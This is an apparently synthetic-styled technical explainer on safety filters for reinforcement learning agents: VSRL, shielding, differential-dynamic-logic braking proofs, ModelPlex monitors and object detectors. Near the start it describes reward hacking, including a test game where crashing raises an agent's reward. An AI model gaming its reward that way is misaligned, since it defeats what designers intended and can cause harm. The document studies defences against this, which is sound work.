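# Filtering a reinforcement learning agent's actions with a formal safety specification checked on detected object coordinates

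## What the filter does and what it is built from

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. A safety filter is a separate program that checks each proposed action before the machine takes it and replaces any that could lead to harm. When the machine learns from camera images, an object detector, which is a vision program trained to locate objects, converts the pixels into a list of objects and their coordinates. The filter then applies a formula that engineers have proved safe in advance to the coordinates and the proposed action to determine whether the action is allowed.

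The most complete early system of this kind is VSRL (Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. They developed it because industries such as car-making demand strong evidence of safety before a product goes into use, and ordinary reinforcement learning provides little.

### Learning by trial and error

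The learner goes by the name of agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, for instance the position and speed of a robot together with the positions of all obstacles. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as accelerating or turning left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as finding the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

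$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and the expectation is over randomness in the environment and the policy. Many systems, including VSRL, also multiply later rewards by a constant factor for each step (0.99 in VSRL), so that earlier rewards count for more. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that can take the raw image as input.

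An untrained agent doesn't know which actions earn reward, so it has to try them (exploration) before it can settle on the best ones it has found (exploitation). A simulated car that has never hit anything has no data on collisions, so it has no reason to avoid steering into a wall until it does so and receives a bad score. Hunt and colleagues say learning can require millions of unsafe actions, which use up computing time in a simulator but would be accidents on a road.

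Subtracting reward for dangerous actions does not guarantee safety. The agent is penalized only after an accident, so it must have some accidents to learn from them. The penalty must also be the right size. One of the games in VSRL's tests gives the agent 1 point for each X it collects and takes away 1 for each O it touches and 0.01 for each step. Leaving the discount aside, touching an O loses as many points as 100 extra steps, so the penalty deters only shortcuts that save fewer than 100 steps. That is enough on a small board, but on a large map a route with a collision could earn more reward. Hunt and colleagues mention a trade-off that is much harder to quantify, between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency.

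Another of their games deliberately creates an incentive to crash. The agent earns reward by picking up messes, and any obstacle it hits disappears and leaves a random number of new messes behind, so crashing can increase its reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend.

The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that even after training, when an agent has stopped exploring and always takes the action it rates best, it may still choose an unsafe one. Hunt and colleagues judge that a purely statistical guarantee of safety would take an unrealistic amount of data, and that numerical testing alone cannot, even in theory, guarantee safety in every case, including rare ones.

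### One pass through the loop

A safety filter prevents an agent from taking dangerous actions without changing its reward. For example, an overhead camera might film a robot on a flat floor with two hazards. The agent's network turns the camera image into a probability for each available action, say 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for four actions, and the agent samples one action from these probabilities.

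The detector processes the same image and outputs a list of objects with their coordinates: robot at (11, 4), hazards at (3, 10) and (7, 10). In the conference version of the VSRL paper, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) assume that separate sensors measure speed and heading, so the vision system doesn't have to infer them.

The filter then evaluates the controller monitor, the formula that determines whether the action is allowed. The monitor enforces a safety specification, a formal statement of which states are acceptable. Here, the specification requires the robot to keep more than a fixed margin from every hazard. The nearer hazard is √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2 units away, so the present state may well be acceptable. But the result also depends on how far the robot could travel before its next decision, and on whether it could still stop in time from there. If the action is allowed, it runs unchanged.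 Otherwise, the filter substitutes an allowed action, which VSRL picks at random. The environment then returns a new image and a reward, and the loop repeats.

Much of the work happens before the agent takes its first action and doesn't involve the agent. Engineers write down the specification, a motion model (the equations for how the robot and the hazards can move between two decisions), and a rough description of a safe controller, such as "brake if too close to a hazard, otherwise do anything". They then use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to an unacceptable state. The controller monitor is derived from this proof. Separately, they train the detector. VSRL uses synthetic training pictures, which a program makes by pasting one photograph or drawing of each relevant object onto a background in many positions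 and rotations.

This division puts the hard computation, the proof, where there is plenty of time. No algorithm can settle every proof of this kind, and people often have to guide the prover. Checking an action only requires putting numbers into a single arithmetic expression, whose size grows linearly with the number of object types. At run time, the detector needs more computation than this check. Hunt and colleagues report that CenterNet, the detector design they adapted, processes 52 to 142 images per second, which is fast enough for many control tasks.

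### Why the check comes before the action

A filter has to keep the agent out of harmful states and out of every state from which harm is unavoidable, and it can do so only by blocking the actions that lead there. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, so an alarm that goes off 30 metres from a wall is accurate but too late to prevent a crash. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give a similar example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when no sensor could report anything abnormal.

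The worked example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A tank at 94 litres is still safe, but if the valve opens then, it must stay open for three seconds. That could add 6 litres and bring the level to 100 if nobody draws water in that time. The filter therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level runs low, the filter forces the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

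Between those levels, the three-second rule is the only limit on the learner's actions. Its task is to save heating energy, but it isn't given the relationship between energy use and filling level. It can learn this by experiment, since the filter forbids an action only if the action could end in a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues call this property minimum interference. It distinguishes a useful filter from one that keeps the system safe by shutting it down.

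### What the agent receives and what the filter receives

In VSRL, the agent and the filter start from the same image. The agent's network takes in the whole image, while the controller monitor receives only the coordinates of safety-relevant objects and any readings from other sensors.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) applied a precursor of VSRL to the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird must pick up seed while avoiding a car and a coyote. Seed matters a great deal for the score but not for safety, so the filter needs to locate only the bird, the car and the coyote. The agent can learn what seed looks like and what it is worth from the pixels and the reward, without a seed detector. Similarly, in the game of Xs and Os, VSRL's detector finds the agent and the Os and ignores the Xs.

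Earlier methods had no such split. According to Hunt and colleagues, they assumed that the reward depended on the same symbols as the safety check, so anything that affected the reward needed a symbol too. This required more labelling and tied the safety system to one task. With the split, a filter that keeps a robot away from people can work for both a parcel-fetching robot and a floor-sweeping one, provided they move in the same way and face the same hazards.

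Because of this split, the proof covers the actions that the monitor allows, whatever produced them, and not the policy network, which may have millions of parameters whose workings nobody understands. Engineers can therefore retrain the agent or change its learning algorithm without redoing the proof.

Someone has to decide in advance which objects belong on the list, and a hazard missing from the list has no coordinates, so it cannot affect the check. The filter also doesn't check whether the agent does its job. Fulton and colleagues describe safety constraints as necessary but not sufficient for good control. For example, a robot that never moves will satisfy many distance rules without doing its job.

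### Shields, proofs and the step to images

Two lines of research led to VSRL. The first concerns shields, an older term that here means safety filters computed for models with finitely many states and actions. Engineers had proposed shields for ordinary control systems before Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning. Their shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or correct the chosen action afterward.

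Computing a shield means solving a game in which the environment is the opponent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a procedure that starts with the set of states that violate the specification. It repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the agent does, until there are no more to add. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to stay outside the set. In the review's example, a drone moves on a grid in wind that can push it off course. One free cell beside a building counts as dangerous because both of the drone's moves there could end in the wall.

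For the water tank, this game has 602 states, few enough for a computer to solve it immediately. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a finite model can only approximate them. Researchers still work on finite shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically builds the model from a small grid world and computes the shield once, before training.

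The other line of work handles continuous motion directly. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, derived their filter from a proof in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous movement. They tested it on a simulated cruise control, in which a car following another can brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the leader. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The car crashed from 10,492 of these states without the filter and from none with it.

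However, the filtered car did not drive well. From 12,375 starting states it braked too often and lost the car in front, and it followed steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for the unfiltered learner. The proof established which actions were safe, but the learner still had to choose well among them.

Fulton and Platzer's filter also had a second check, which VSRL later left out. After each step, the filter compared the observed movement with the motion model. If the two disagreed, it let the agent try any action, because a proof based on the wrong physics no longer identifies the safe actions. Later work has kept the basic design. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on it directly, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a monitor that switches to a fallback controller whenever an action fails the check.

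In their 2018 paper, Fulton and Platzer assumed that the agent "can directly observe the entire state". This is easy to arrange in a simulator, which stores the exact position of every car, but a robot with a camera has no such record. The Road Runner system began to relax this assumption by using template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the screen until it fits. VSRL replaced the templates with a trained detector and ran a controller monitor from a dL proof on the detector's output. It took no unsafe actions during training in any of its four simulated environments. Its safety theorem assumes, among other conditions, that every detected position lies within a known distance of the true one.

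## Writing the safety specification and proving it

Engineers derive a controller monitor from an everyday requirement such as "do not hit the obstacle". The requirement describes states, but the filter must accept or reject actions, which affect the state over the following seconds. Engineers therefore work out which actions keep the requirement true from then on, and prove that those actions do so. The simplest case is a vehicle driving straight at a fixed obstacle whose distance is known exactly.

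### The braking condition

Let d be the gap in metres and v the speed. The safety specification is d > 0. The vehicle can brake at up to B metres per second squared. It chooses an acceleration a at least once every T seconds and holds it until the next choice. A negative a means braking.

Checking only d > 0 before each action would give a warning too late to brake, like the alarm 30 metres from the wall in the earlier example. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can watch for a violation, suspend the program and handle the error, whereas a physical system cannot go back and try something else.

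The condition therefore has to cover the whole future, but it only needs to look one decision ahead. An acceleration is safe if the vehicle can hold it for T seconds and then still stop before the obstacle by braking fully. In T seconds the vehicle covers vT + aT²/2 metres and reaches speed v + aT. Full braking from a speed w takes w²/(2B) metres. The gap must exceed the sum:

$$d > vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

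Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms gives the usual form of the braking condition:

$$2Bd > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv)$$

The v² accounts for stopping if the vehicle brakes at once. The rest is the price of doing something else for T seconds first, and it vanishes when a = −B. For a vehicle at 6 metres per second with B = 4 and T = 0.5, the required gaps are:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance covered in T (m) | Speed after T (m/s) | Stopping distance from there (m) | Gap must exceed (m) |
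|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3.25 | 7 | 6.125 | 9.375 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| −4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |

At a gap of 8 metres, the filter would let the vehicle coast or brake but would block an acceleration of 2. Faster decisions make the filter less restrictive, so with T = 0.25 it would allow the same acceleration at a gap of about 6.8 metres.

### Describing the vehicle as a program

The calculation above covers one decision. A proof has to cover any number of decisions, every allowed choice at each of them and every instant in between. dL, the logic behind VSRL's proofs, can express all of this in one line. It describes the system as a hybrid program, a short program that mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations. Hunt and colleagues list seven constructs:

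| Symbol | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| $x := \theta$ | set x to the value of θ |
| $x := *$ | set x to any real number |
| $?F$ | go on only if F is true |
| $\alpha;\ \beta$ | run α, then β |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | run either α or β |
| $\alpha^*$ | run α any number of times, including none |
| $\{x' = \theta\ \&\ F\}$ | let x change at rate θ, for any length of time, while F stays true |

The vehicle's program has two parts. Write C(a) for the braking condition and A for the maximum acceleration:

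$$\text{ctrl} \equiv a := *;\ ?(-B \le a \le A \wedge C(a))$$

$$\text{plant} \equiv t := 0;\ \{d' = -v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ v \ge 0 \wedge t \le T\}$$

The controller, ctrl, chooses any acceleration and continues only if that acceleration is within the vehicle's limits and meets the braking condition (∧ means "and"). The motion model, plant, first resets the clock. The gap then shrinks at rate v, the speed changes at rate a and the clock runs, as long as the speed is not negative and the clock has not passed T. The model requires v ≥ 0 because brakes can stop a vehicle but cannot push it backwards.

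This ctrl cannot drive on its own, because it does not specify which safe acceleration to choose. One proof therefore covers any policy network whose accelerations meet the test, because each such choice is one way of running ctrl.

The claim to prove is:

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [\{\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}\}^*]\ \text{safe}$$

The arrow means "if … then", and the square brackets mean "after every run of". The whole line means that if the starting state satisfies init, then safe is true after every run of any number of rounds of control followed by motion. Because the motion may end at any moment up to T, safe must also be true between decisions, so the vehicle cannot pass through the obstacle during a step.

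For the vehicle, the condition safe is d > 0. The condition init must exclude starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable, so it requires a gap larger than the current stopping distance.

### The invariant

Nobody can check infinitely many rounds one by one. The proof instead uses an invariant J, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and survives every round. For the vehicle, J is "the vehicle can still stop in time":

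$$J \equiv v \ge 0 \wedge d > \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

The prover then has three things to establish.

- **init → J.** The starting condition implies the invariant. Here it does so by construction.
- **J → safe.** The invariant implies the specification. A gap larger than a stopping distance is larger than zero.
- **J → [ctrl; plant] J.** If the invariant holds before one round of control and motion, it holds afterwards, whatever allowed action the controller took and however long the motion lasted.

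Together, these obligations prove safety for an unlimited time by induction, since the condition holds at the start and each round preserves it. Hunt and colleagues write the last obligation with a star, meaning any number of rounds, but use it for one round in their proof. The two forms are equivalent because a condition preserved by every single round is also preserved by any number of them.

Preserving J is where the work lies, and for the vehicle the argument is short enough to follow by hand. After t seconds the gap is d − vt − at²/2 and the speed is v + at. Substituting these into J and rearranging gives

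$$2Bd > v^2 + (a+B)(at^2 + 2tv)$$

This is the braking condition with t in place of T. The controller has checked it only for T, so the proof must show that it also holds at every earlier time. The term at² + 2tv grows at rate 2(v + at), which is twice the current speed, so it never shrinks while the vehicle moves forward. Since a + B is also never negative, the condition is hardest to satisfy at T, where the controller has checked it.

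Whenever the invariant J holds, full braking meets the braking condition, because with a = −B the condition reduces to 2Bd > v². Full braking can therefore serve as the fallback at every step, so the filter always has an action to permit.

### When the vehicle stops before the next decision

The argument holds only if the vehicle keeps moving for all T seconds. If it brakes to a stop sooner, so that v + aT < 0, the formula is too lenient. It calculates the position at time T as if the vehicle had reversed after stopping, but the real vehicle stays at its furthest point.

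Suppose a vehicle moving at 0.5 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared, with B = 4 and T = 0.5 as before. The braking condition requires a gap of 3.1 centimetres, but the vehicle travels 6.25 centimetres before it stops after a quarter of a second. If the gap were 5 centimetres, the monitor would allow this action and the vehicle would collide.

The repair is to use the actual stopping distance whenever v + aT < 0:

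$$d > -\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues make this split in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) for a robot that may choose any acceleration within its limits. They explain that the original distance shows only that the robot is clear of the obstacle at the end of the interval, though it may have collided earlier.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* has the same split and adds a case for unreliable brakes. The car can always brake with some minimum force and sometimes with more. If the controller commands more than the minimum, the condition still uses only the minimum, because the extra force may not be available a moment later.

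Fulton and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing fewer actions. In their model of a car approaching a stop sign, the car may brake fully at any time and may accelerate fully if the braking condition holds, and neither action needs the extra case. The introductory example in the VSRL paper allows every acceleration from −B to A but has no case for an early stop.

### Moving hazards, robots and other cars

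VSRL's driving and navigation experiments reused models that other researchers had verified. Hunt and colleagues took the cruise-control model from a 2016 tutorial by Quesel and colleagues. For the two games in which a robot moves among obstacles, they used a ground-robot model that Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer published in 2013.

The 2016 study by Mitsch and colleagues shows how such robot models grow out of the one-dimensional case. In the basic version, the robot drives along arcs on a flat floor among fixed obstacles. It may accelerate if its distance to every obstacle exceeds

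$$\frac{v^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}T^2 + Tv\right)$$

This is the braking condition divided by 2B, with the maximum acceleration A in place of a. A robot that follows a curve ends up no further from its starting point than one that travels the same distance in a straight line.

The proof uses that fact to avoid sines and cosines. It shows that the robot never leaves a square around its previous position, with a half-width equal to the distance it has driven. The model defines distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. For the robot at (11, 4) and the hazard at (7, 10) in the earlier example, this distance is 6 units, while the true distance is 7.2. The simplification makes the arithmetic easier but the robot somewhat more cautious than necessary.

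Because the proof uses symbols instead of fixed numbers, engineers can substitute the values for any robot. Mitsch and colleagues consider one that accelerates and brakes at up to 1 metre per second squared and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. It may start to accelerate at speeds up to 1.48 metres per second with 1.25 metres of clearance, as in a corridor, but only up to 0.61 metres per second with 0.25 metres, as in a doorway. Designers can use such results to decide whether better brakes or a faster computer would help more.

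A moving obstacle can keep approaching until the robot has stopped, which takes T + (v + aT)/B seconds. If the obstacle can approach at up to V metres per second, the required gap grows by V times that stopping time. For the vehicle in the first table, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping time is 2.25 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second therefore adds about 3.4 metres to the gap, and a cyclist at 6 metres per second adds 13.5 metres.

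The specification also has to change, because no robot can prevent a moving obstacle from driving into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove "passive safety", which means no contact occurs while the robot is moving. A robot could satisfy this by stopping right in front of an oncoming vehicle. Their stronger version, "passive friendly safety", also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to react and brake.

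A car can follow more closely behind another car travelling in the same direction than behind a stationary obstacle, because the car in front moves forward while it brakes. The safety condition in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* therefore compares where the two cars would come to rest. If the car in front is also doing 6 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it will travel at least another 2.25 metres. The follower that needed 9.375 metres now needs 7.125, not counting the length of the cars. If the front car can brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, that gap is too short.

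### From the proof to the controller monitor

KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for dL. It breaks a claim about a program into claims about the program's parts until only arithmetic statements remain, then settles those. The user usually supplies the invariant and a script that guides the search. For the car-following model, KeYmaera X checked the 21,068-step proof of the main safety theorem in 14.7 seconds, including 8.2 seconds on arithmetic. Such figures exclude the time people spent finding the right invariant.

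The theorem is about ctrl, but at run time the filter has to judge a particular action from a neural network. A method called ModelPlex connects the two by asking whether ctrl could have produced this action in this state. In dL, angle brackets mean "after some run of", so the question becomes

$$\langle \text{ctrl} \rangle\ (a^+ = a)$$

where a⁺ is the acceleration that the agent proposes. ModelPlex rewrites this step by step with the rules of the logic. "Set a to any number" turns into "there is a number a such that", and the test turns into an "and":

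$$\exists a\ (-B \le a \le A \wedge C(a) \wedge a^+ = a)$$

The only candidate for a is a⁺ itself, so the rewriting can put a⁺ in its place and drop the "there is". What remains is the controller monitor:

$$-B \le a^+ \le A\ \wedge\ 2Bd > v^2 + (a^+ + B)(a^+T^2 + 2Tv)$$

The formula contains no programs, differential equations or unknowns. If it is true for the current readings and the proposed action, ctrl could have taken that action. The proof then guarantees that J still holds after the motion, provided J held before and the motion follows the model.

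For this vehicle, the monitor is just the test inside ctrl, which an engineer could have copied by hand. Monitors for real controllers are more complicated. The neural network in the car-following study has three outputs, for braking, idling and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest output. The monitor that ModelPlex derived for it also included clocks and past accelerations, which the network does not receive as inputs. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, who ran the study, wrote a shorter formula and used KeYmaera X to prove it equivalent to the monitor under stated assumptions. That proof took 105 seconds, longer than any other in the study.

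The computer that evaluates the formula can also introduce errors. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex monitors are correct in exact real arithmetic, whereas processors round. The tool VeriPhy generates machine code from the monitor, with a proof that covers the rounding. In their experiments, Prebet and colleagues used an ordinary Python version, which lacks that guarantee.

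Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback action restores safety after a bad decision, because the filter catches the decision before it reaches the motors. Departures from the motion model are harder to handle because they appear only in measurements taken after the vehicle has moved.

Some researchers hope to automate the writing as well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) could translate written requirements and failed proofs into candidate monitors. It adds that drafting a monitor does not itself provide assurance, and that some verified properties cannot be monitored directly at run time. A drafted specification would still need a proof, and someone would have to confirm that it expresses what the designers meant.

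### Other ways to write the specification

Fulton and colleagues say that the choice of logic is not essential to their approach. The choice does affect how much people have to supply and what they get in return.

dL asks for differential equations and usually for a person who can find an invariant. In return it gives a formula that holds for every value of the symbols, at every instant and for an unlimited time. That suits a filter that works from coordinates, because the coordinates go straight into the formula.

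Temporal logic describes sequences of states with words such as "always", "next" and "until". This makes it easy to write rules about order and duration, such as requiring the water tank's valve to keep each setting for three seconds. Temporal logic requires a finite list of states and actions, and the possible transitions between states. A computer can then calculate the allowed actions, so nobody has to find an invariant.

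The difficulty is the number of states. If a robot and two moving hazards can each occupy any cell of a 100-by-100 grid, there are 10¹² combinations of positions, before counting speeds. The guarantee also applies only to the grid, so someone must separately show that the grid captures everything the real robot can do between cells. Hunt and colleagues say that most earlier methods for formally constrained learning are limited to discrete time.

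Control barrier functions come from control engineering. The designer supplies a function h that is positive in the safe region, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. For the vehicle, a natural choice is the spare distance, h = d − v²/(2B), which is the same quantity that the invariant keeps positive. The rule is that h may decrease at a rate of at most αh, where α is a constant that the designer picks. Working out the rate of change gives a limit on the acceleration:

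$$a \le \frac{\alpha B h}{v} - B$$

At 6 metres per second with a gap of 7.5 metres and B = 4, h is 3 metres. With α = 1 per second, the vehicle must brake at 2 metres per second squared or harder, but with α = 2 it may coast. As h approaches zero, the minimum required braking approaches full braking, so the vehicle slows progressively.

Such a limit is quick to compute, and it suits continuous actions because the filter can move a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one. The designer still has to find h and show that the brakes are always strong enough to satisfy the rule. The basic form also assumes that the controller can adjust its action at every instant. A controller that holds an action for T seconds needs an additional margin, whereas the dL condition already accounts for T.

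### Errors that a proof does not catch

A theorem prover checks the formula people typed, which may differ from the one they meant. The introductory example in the VSRL paper contains such an error. A point at position x moves forward and must not hit an obstacle at position o, so the gap ahead is o − x. Hunt and colleagues print it as x − o in both the 2020 preprint and the 2021 conference version. With that sign, the obstacle is behind the point, which can only move away from it. The printed claim is true and a prover could confirm it, but the proof would not cover an obstacle ahead. The stop-sign model by Fulton and colleagues has the right order, m − x, where m is the position of the sign. The error is in a teaching example, and VSRL's driving and navigation experiments used the separately verified models.

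Correcting the sign would expose the missing case for an early stop. The claim would then be false for a vehicle that brakes gently at low speed, and an attempted proof would fail on that case. Formal proof is useful in practice because, once the statement describes the right situation, a proof can't be completed with a case overlooked.

A safety claim can also be vacuously true. It describes what holds after every run of the controller, so if no action can pass the controller's test, there are no runs and the controller is provably safe. A real vehicle would be stuck, with no permitted action. Including a fallback action that has no test, as in the stop-sign model, prevents this.

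A filter may allow plenty of actions and still keep the robot from ever reaching its destination. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove separately that their robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. For the intersection, they have to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because a vehicle parked in the intersection would block the robot forever.

A robot's software can miss hazards even when its model has been proved safe. The basic robot models by Mitsch and colleagues contain one obstacle, whose position is set arbitrarily before each decision. Because the proof covers every possible position, it covers any number of obstacles. A later model represents each obstacle separately, with its own speed limit, so that the robot doesn't have to treat a stationary object as if it could move like a car. The robot's software, however, has to check every obstacle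 or correctly find the nearest one. The obstacles must also obey the speed limits assumed for them, so a model written for pedestrians does not guarantee safety around a faster cyclist, even if the detector locates the cyclist perfectly.

The most common weakness is a motion model that leaves out something the real system can do. The braking condition comes from solving the equations in plant, so if those equations are wrong, the condition is wrong too. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the vehicle in the first table needs 9 metres to stop from 6 metres per second, but a monitor with B = 4 would still accept any distance over 4.5 metres. Mitsch and colleagues handle this by adding a factor for the worst loss of braking force and proving the model again.

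*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* documents several mismatches with a widely available highway simulator. In the simulator's original setup, the "brake" action lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up after this action, because its new target is 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly.

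The new network had also rarely encountered a sudden stop, because cars in the simulator seldom brake hard. When the researchers made the car in front brake hard, the network crashed its car in 996 of 1,000 runs. With the filter, it never crashed, because the motion model in the proof allowed for any acceleration the front car was physically capable of.

A second network produced some crashes even in tests where the car behind braked as hard as it could, although the theorem rules out such crashes. The simulator caused them because it advances time in coarse steps and so computes positions slightly wrong. In the example the researchers examined, the crash under full braking disappeared when they used finer steps.

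## Getting object coordinates from images

The braking condition depends on a gap and a speed, but a camera produces only a grid of brightness values. The detector turns that grid into positions, and the dL proof does not cover this step. Engineers measure how far the detected positions are from the true ones and add a margin to the specification.

### Training on pasted pictures

Detectors usually learn from thousands of photographs in which people have marked every object by hand. Hunt and colleagues avoided that work in VSRL by using a program that pastes pictures of objects onto a background. They needed only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background, because the program chooses the objects' positions and can record them for every picture it makes. The program makes new pictures for every training batch, and the researchers use a separate set of 5,000 to choose which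 version of the network to keep.

The network follows CenterNet, which Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl (2019) introduced in *Objects as Points*. CenterNet treats each object as a single point, the centre of its bounding box, and scores how likely each location in the image is to be a centre. Most detectors at the time instead classified a very large number of candidate boxes and then removed duplicates.

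VSRL's version is small because the graphics of its test environments are simple. It uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, only up to the end of the first residual block, a group of layers that adds its input to its output. The result is a map a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image. For N object classes, each cell of the map holds N scores between 0 and 1, one per class, and two offsets that correct the position.

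In training, the target score y is 1 at the true centre and falls off smoothly around it. If the network gives a cell the score p, the cell adds this much to the total error that training tries to reduce:

$$\begin{cases} -(1-p)^2 \log p & \text{at a true centre} \\ -(1-y)^4\, p^2 \log(1-p) & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

A true centre with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.001 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.3 adds 0.59, so training concentrates on the objects that the network scores poorly. The factor p² similarly reduces the loss from empty cells that already have low scores. Without it, empty cells could outweigh the true centres, since a map of 100 by 100 cells with three hazards has 9,997 cells without a centre. The factor (1 − y)⁴ makes a high score right next to a true centre add almost nothing to the loss.

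### From a map cell to metres

Suppose an overhead camera takes images of 400 by 400 pixels of a floor 20 metres square. Each pixel covers 5 centimetres, and the map has 100 by 100 cells. In one corner of the map, the scores for the class "hazard" are:

| | Column 53 | Column 54 | Column 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Row 21 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Row 22 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

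VSRL reports a detection at each cell that scores at least 0.5 and has no higher-scoring cell among its eight neighbours. The cell scoring 0.88 meets both conditions. The cell scoring 0.52 passes the threshold but has a higher-scoring neighbour, so VSRL lists the hazard only once.

To return to full resolution, the detector multiplies the cell's column and row by 4 and adds the two offsets. If these are 2.6 and 1.4, the centre is at pixel

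$$(54 \times 4 + 2.6,\ 21 \times 4 + 1.4) = (218.6,\ 85.4)$$

At 5 centimetres per pixel, that is (10.93, 4.27) in metres. If the hazard is really at (10.97, 4.22), the error is about 6 centimetres. Without the offsets, the detector would report (10.80, 4.20), which is 17 centimetres off.

The controller monitor receives each object's centre but not its size, for example "hazard at (10.93, 4.27)". Hunt and colleagues left out CenterNet's size estimate because the objects in their environments never change size. The safety margin therefore has to include the distance from each object's centre to its edge.

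A fixed number of centimetres per pixel works only for a camera that looks straight down at a flat floor. For any other view, the system also needs the depth, which is the distance from the camera measured along its viewing direction. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the standard conversion in *VLSA*, which presents AEGIS, a safety filter for robot arms:

$$\begin{bmatrix} X \\ Y \\ Z \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = T \begin{bmatrix} K^{-1}\, d \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

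Here (u, v) is the pixel, d is the depth, K describes the lens, and T describes where the camera is and which way it points. For a lens with a focal length of 800 pixels, a point 200 pixels right of the image centre at a depth of 4 metres lies 200 × 4 / 800 = 1 metre to the right. If the depth sensor reads 4.4 metres instead, the computed point is 10 centimetres too far right and 40 centimetres too far away. Errors in depth thus move an object's computed position along the line of sight, and a shift in that direction hardly changes the image.

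AEGIS also estimates the obstacle's extent. It combines points from two depth cameras, discards the farthest 20%, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. Some collisions still occurred in the tests, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions, and trimming that made an obstacle look smaller than it was.

### Detectors that take a text description

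VSRL's detector can find only the kinds of objects in its training images, so a new kind of hazard requires new training. Open-vocabulary detectors instead take object names as text at run time. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) dates their rapid development from 2023, when Grounding DINO and OWLv2 appeared. In AEGIS, a vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton", and Grounding DINO then locates it.

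SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent model that outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and can follow each one through a video. Its training data contained 4 million different phrases. On the researchers' own benchmark, it reached 74% of estimated human performance.

SAM 3 gives one score for whether the named thing is in the image (the presence score) and another for each outline of where it might be, then multiplies the two. An outline that scores 0.8 in an image with a presence score of 0.5 ends up at 0.4. This suppresses false detections, but a presence score that is too low lowers the scores of all the pedestrians in the image at once. When Carion and colleagues added the presence score, the model's score for telling whether a thing was present rose from 0.77 to 0.82, where the maximum is 1. Its score for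 outlining things in images that contained them fell slightly, from 65.4 to 63.4 out of 100.

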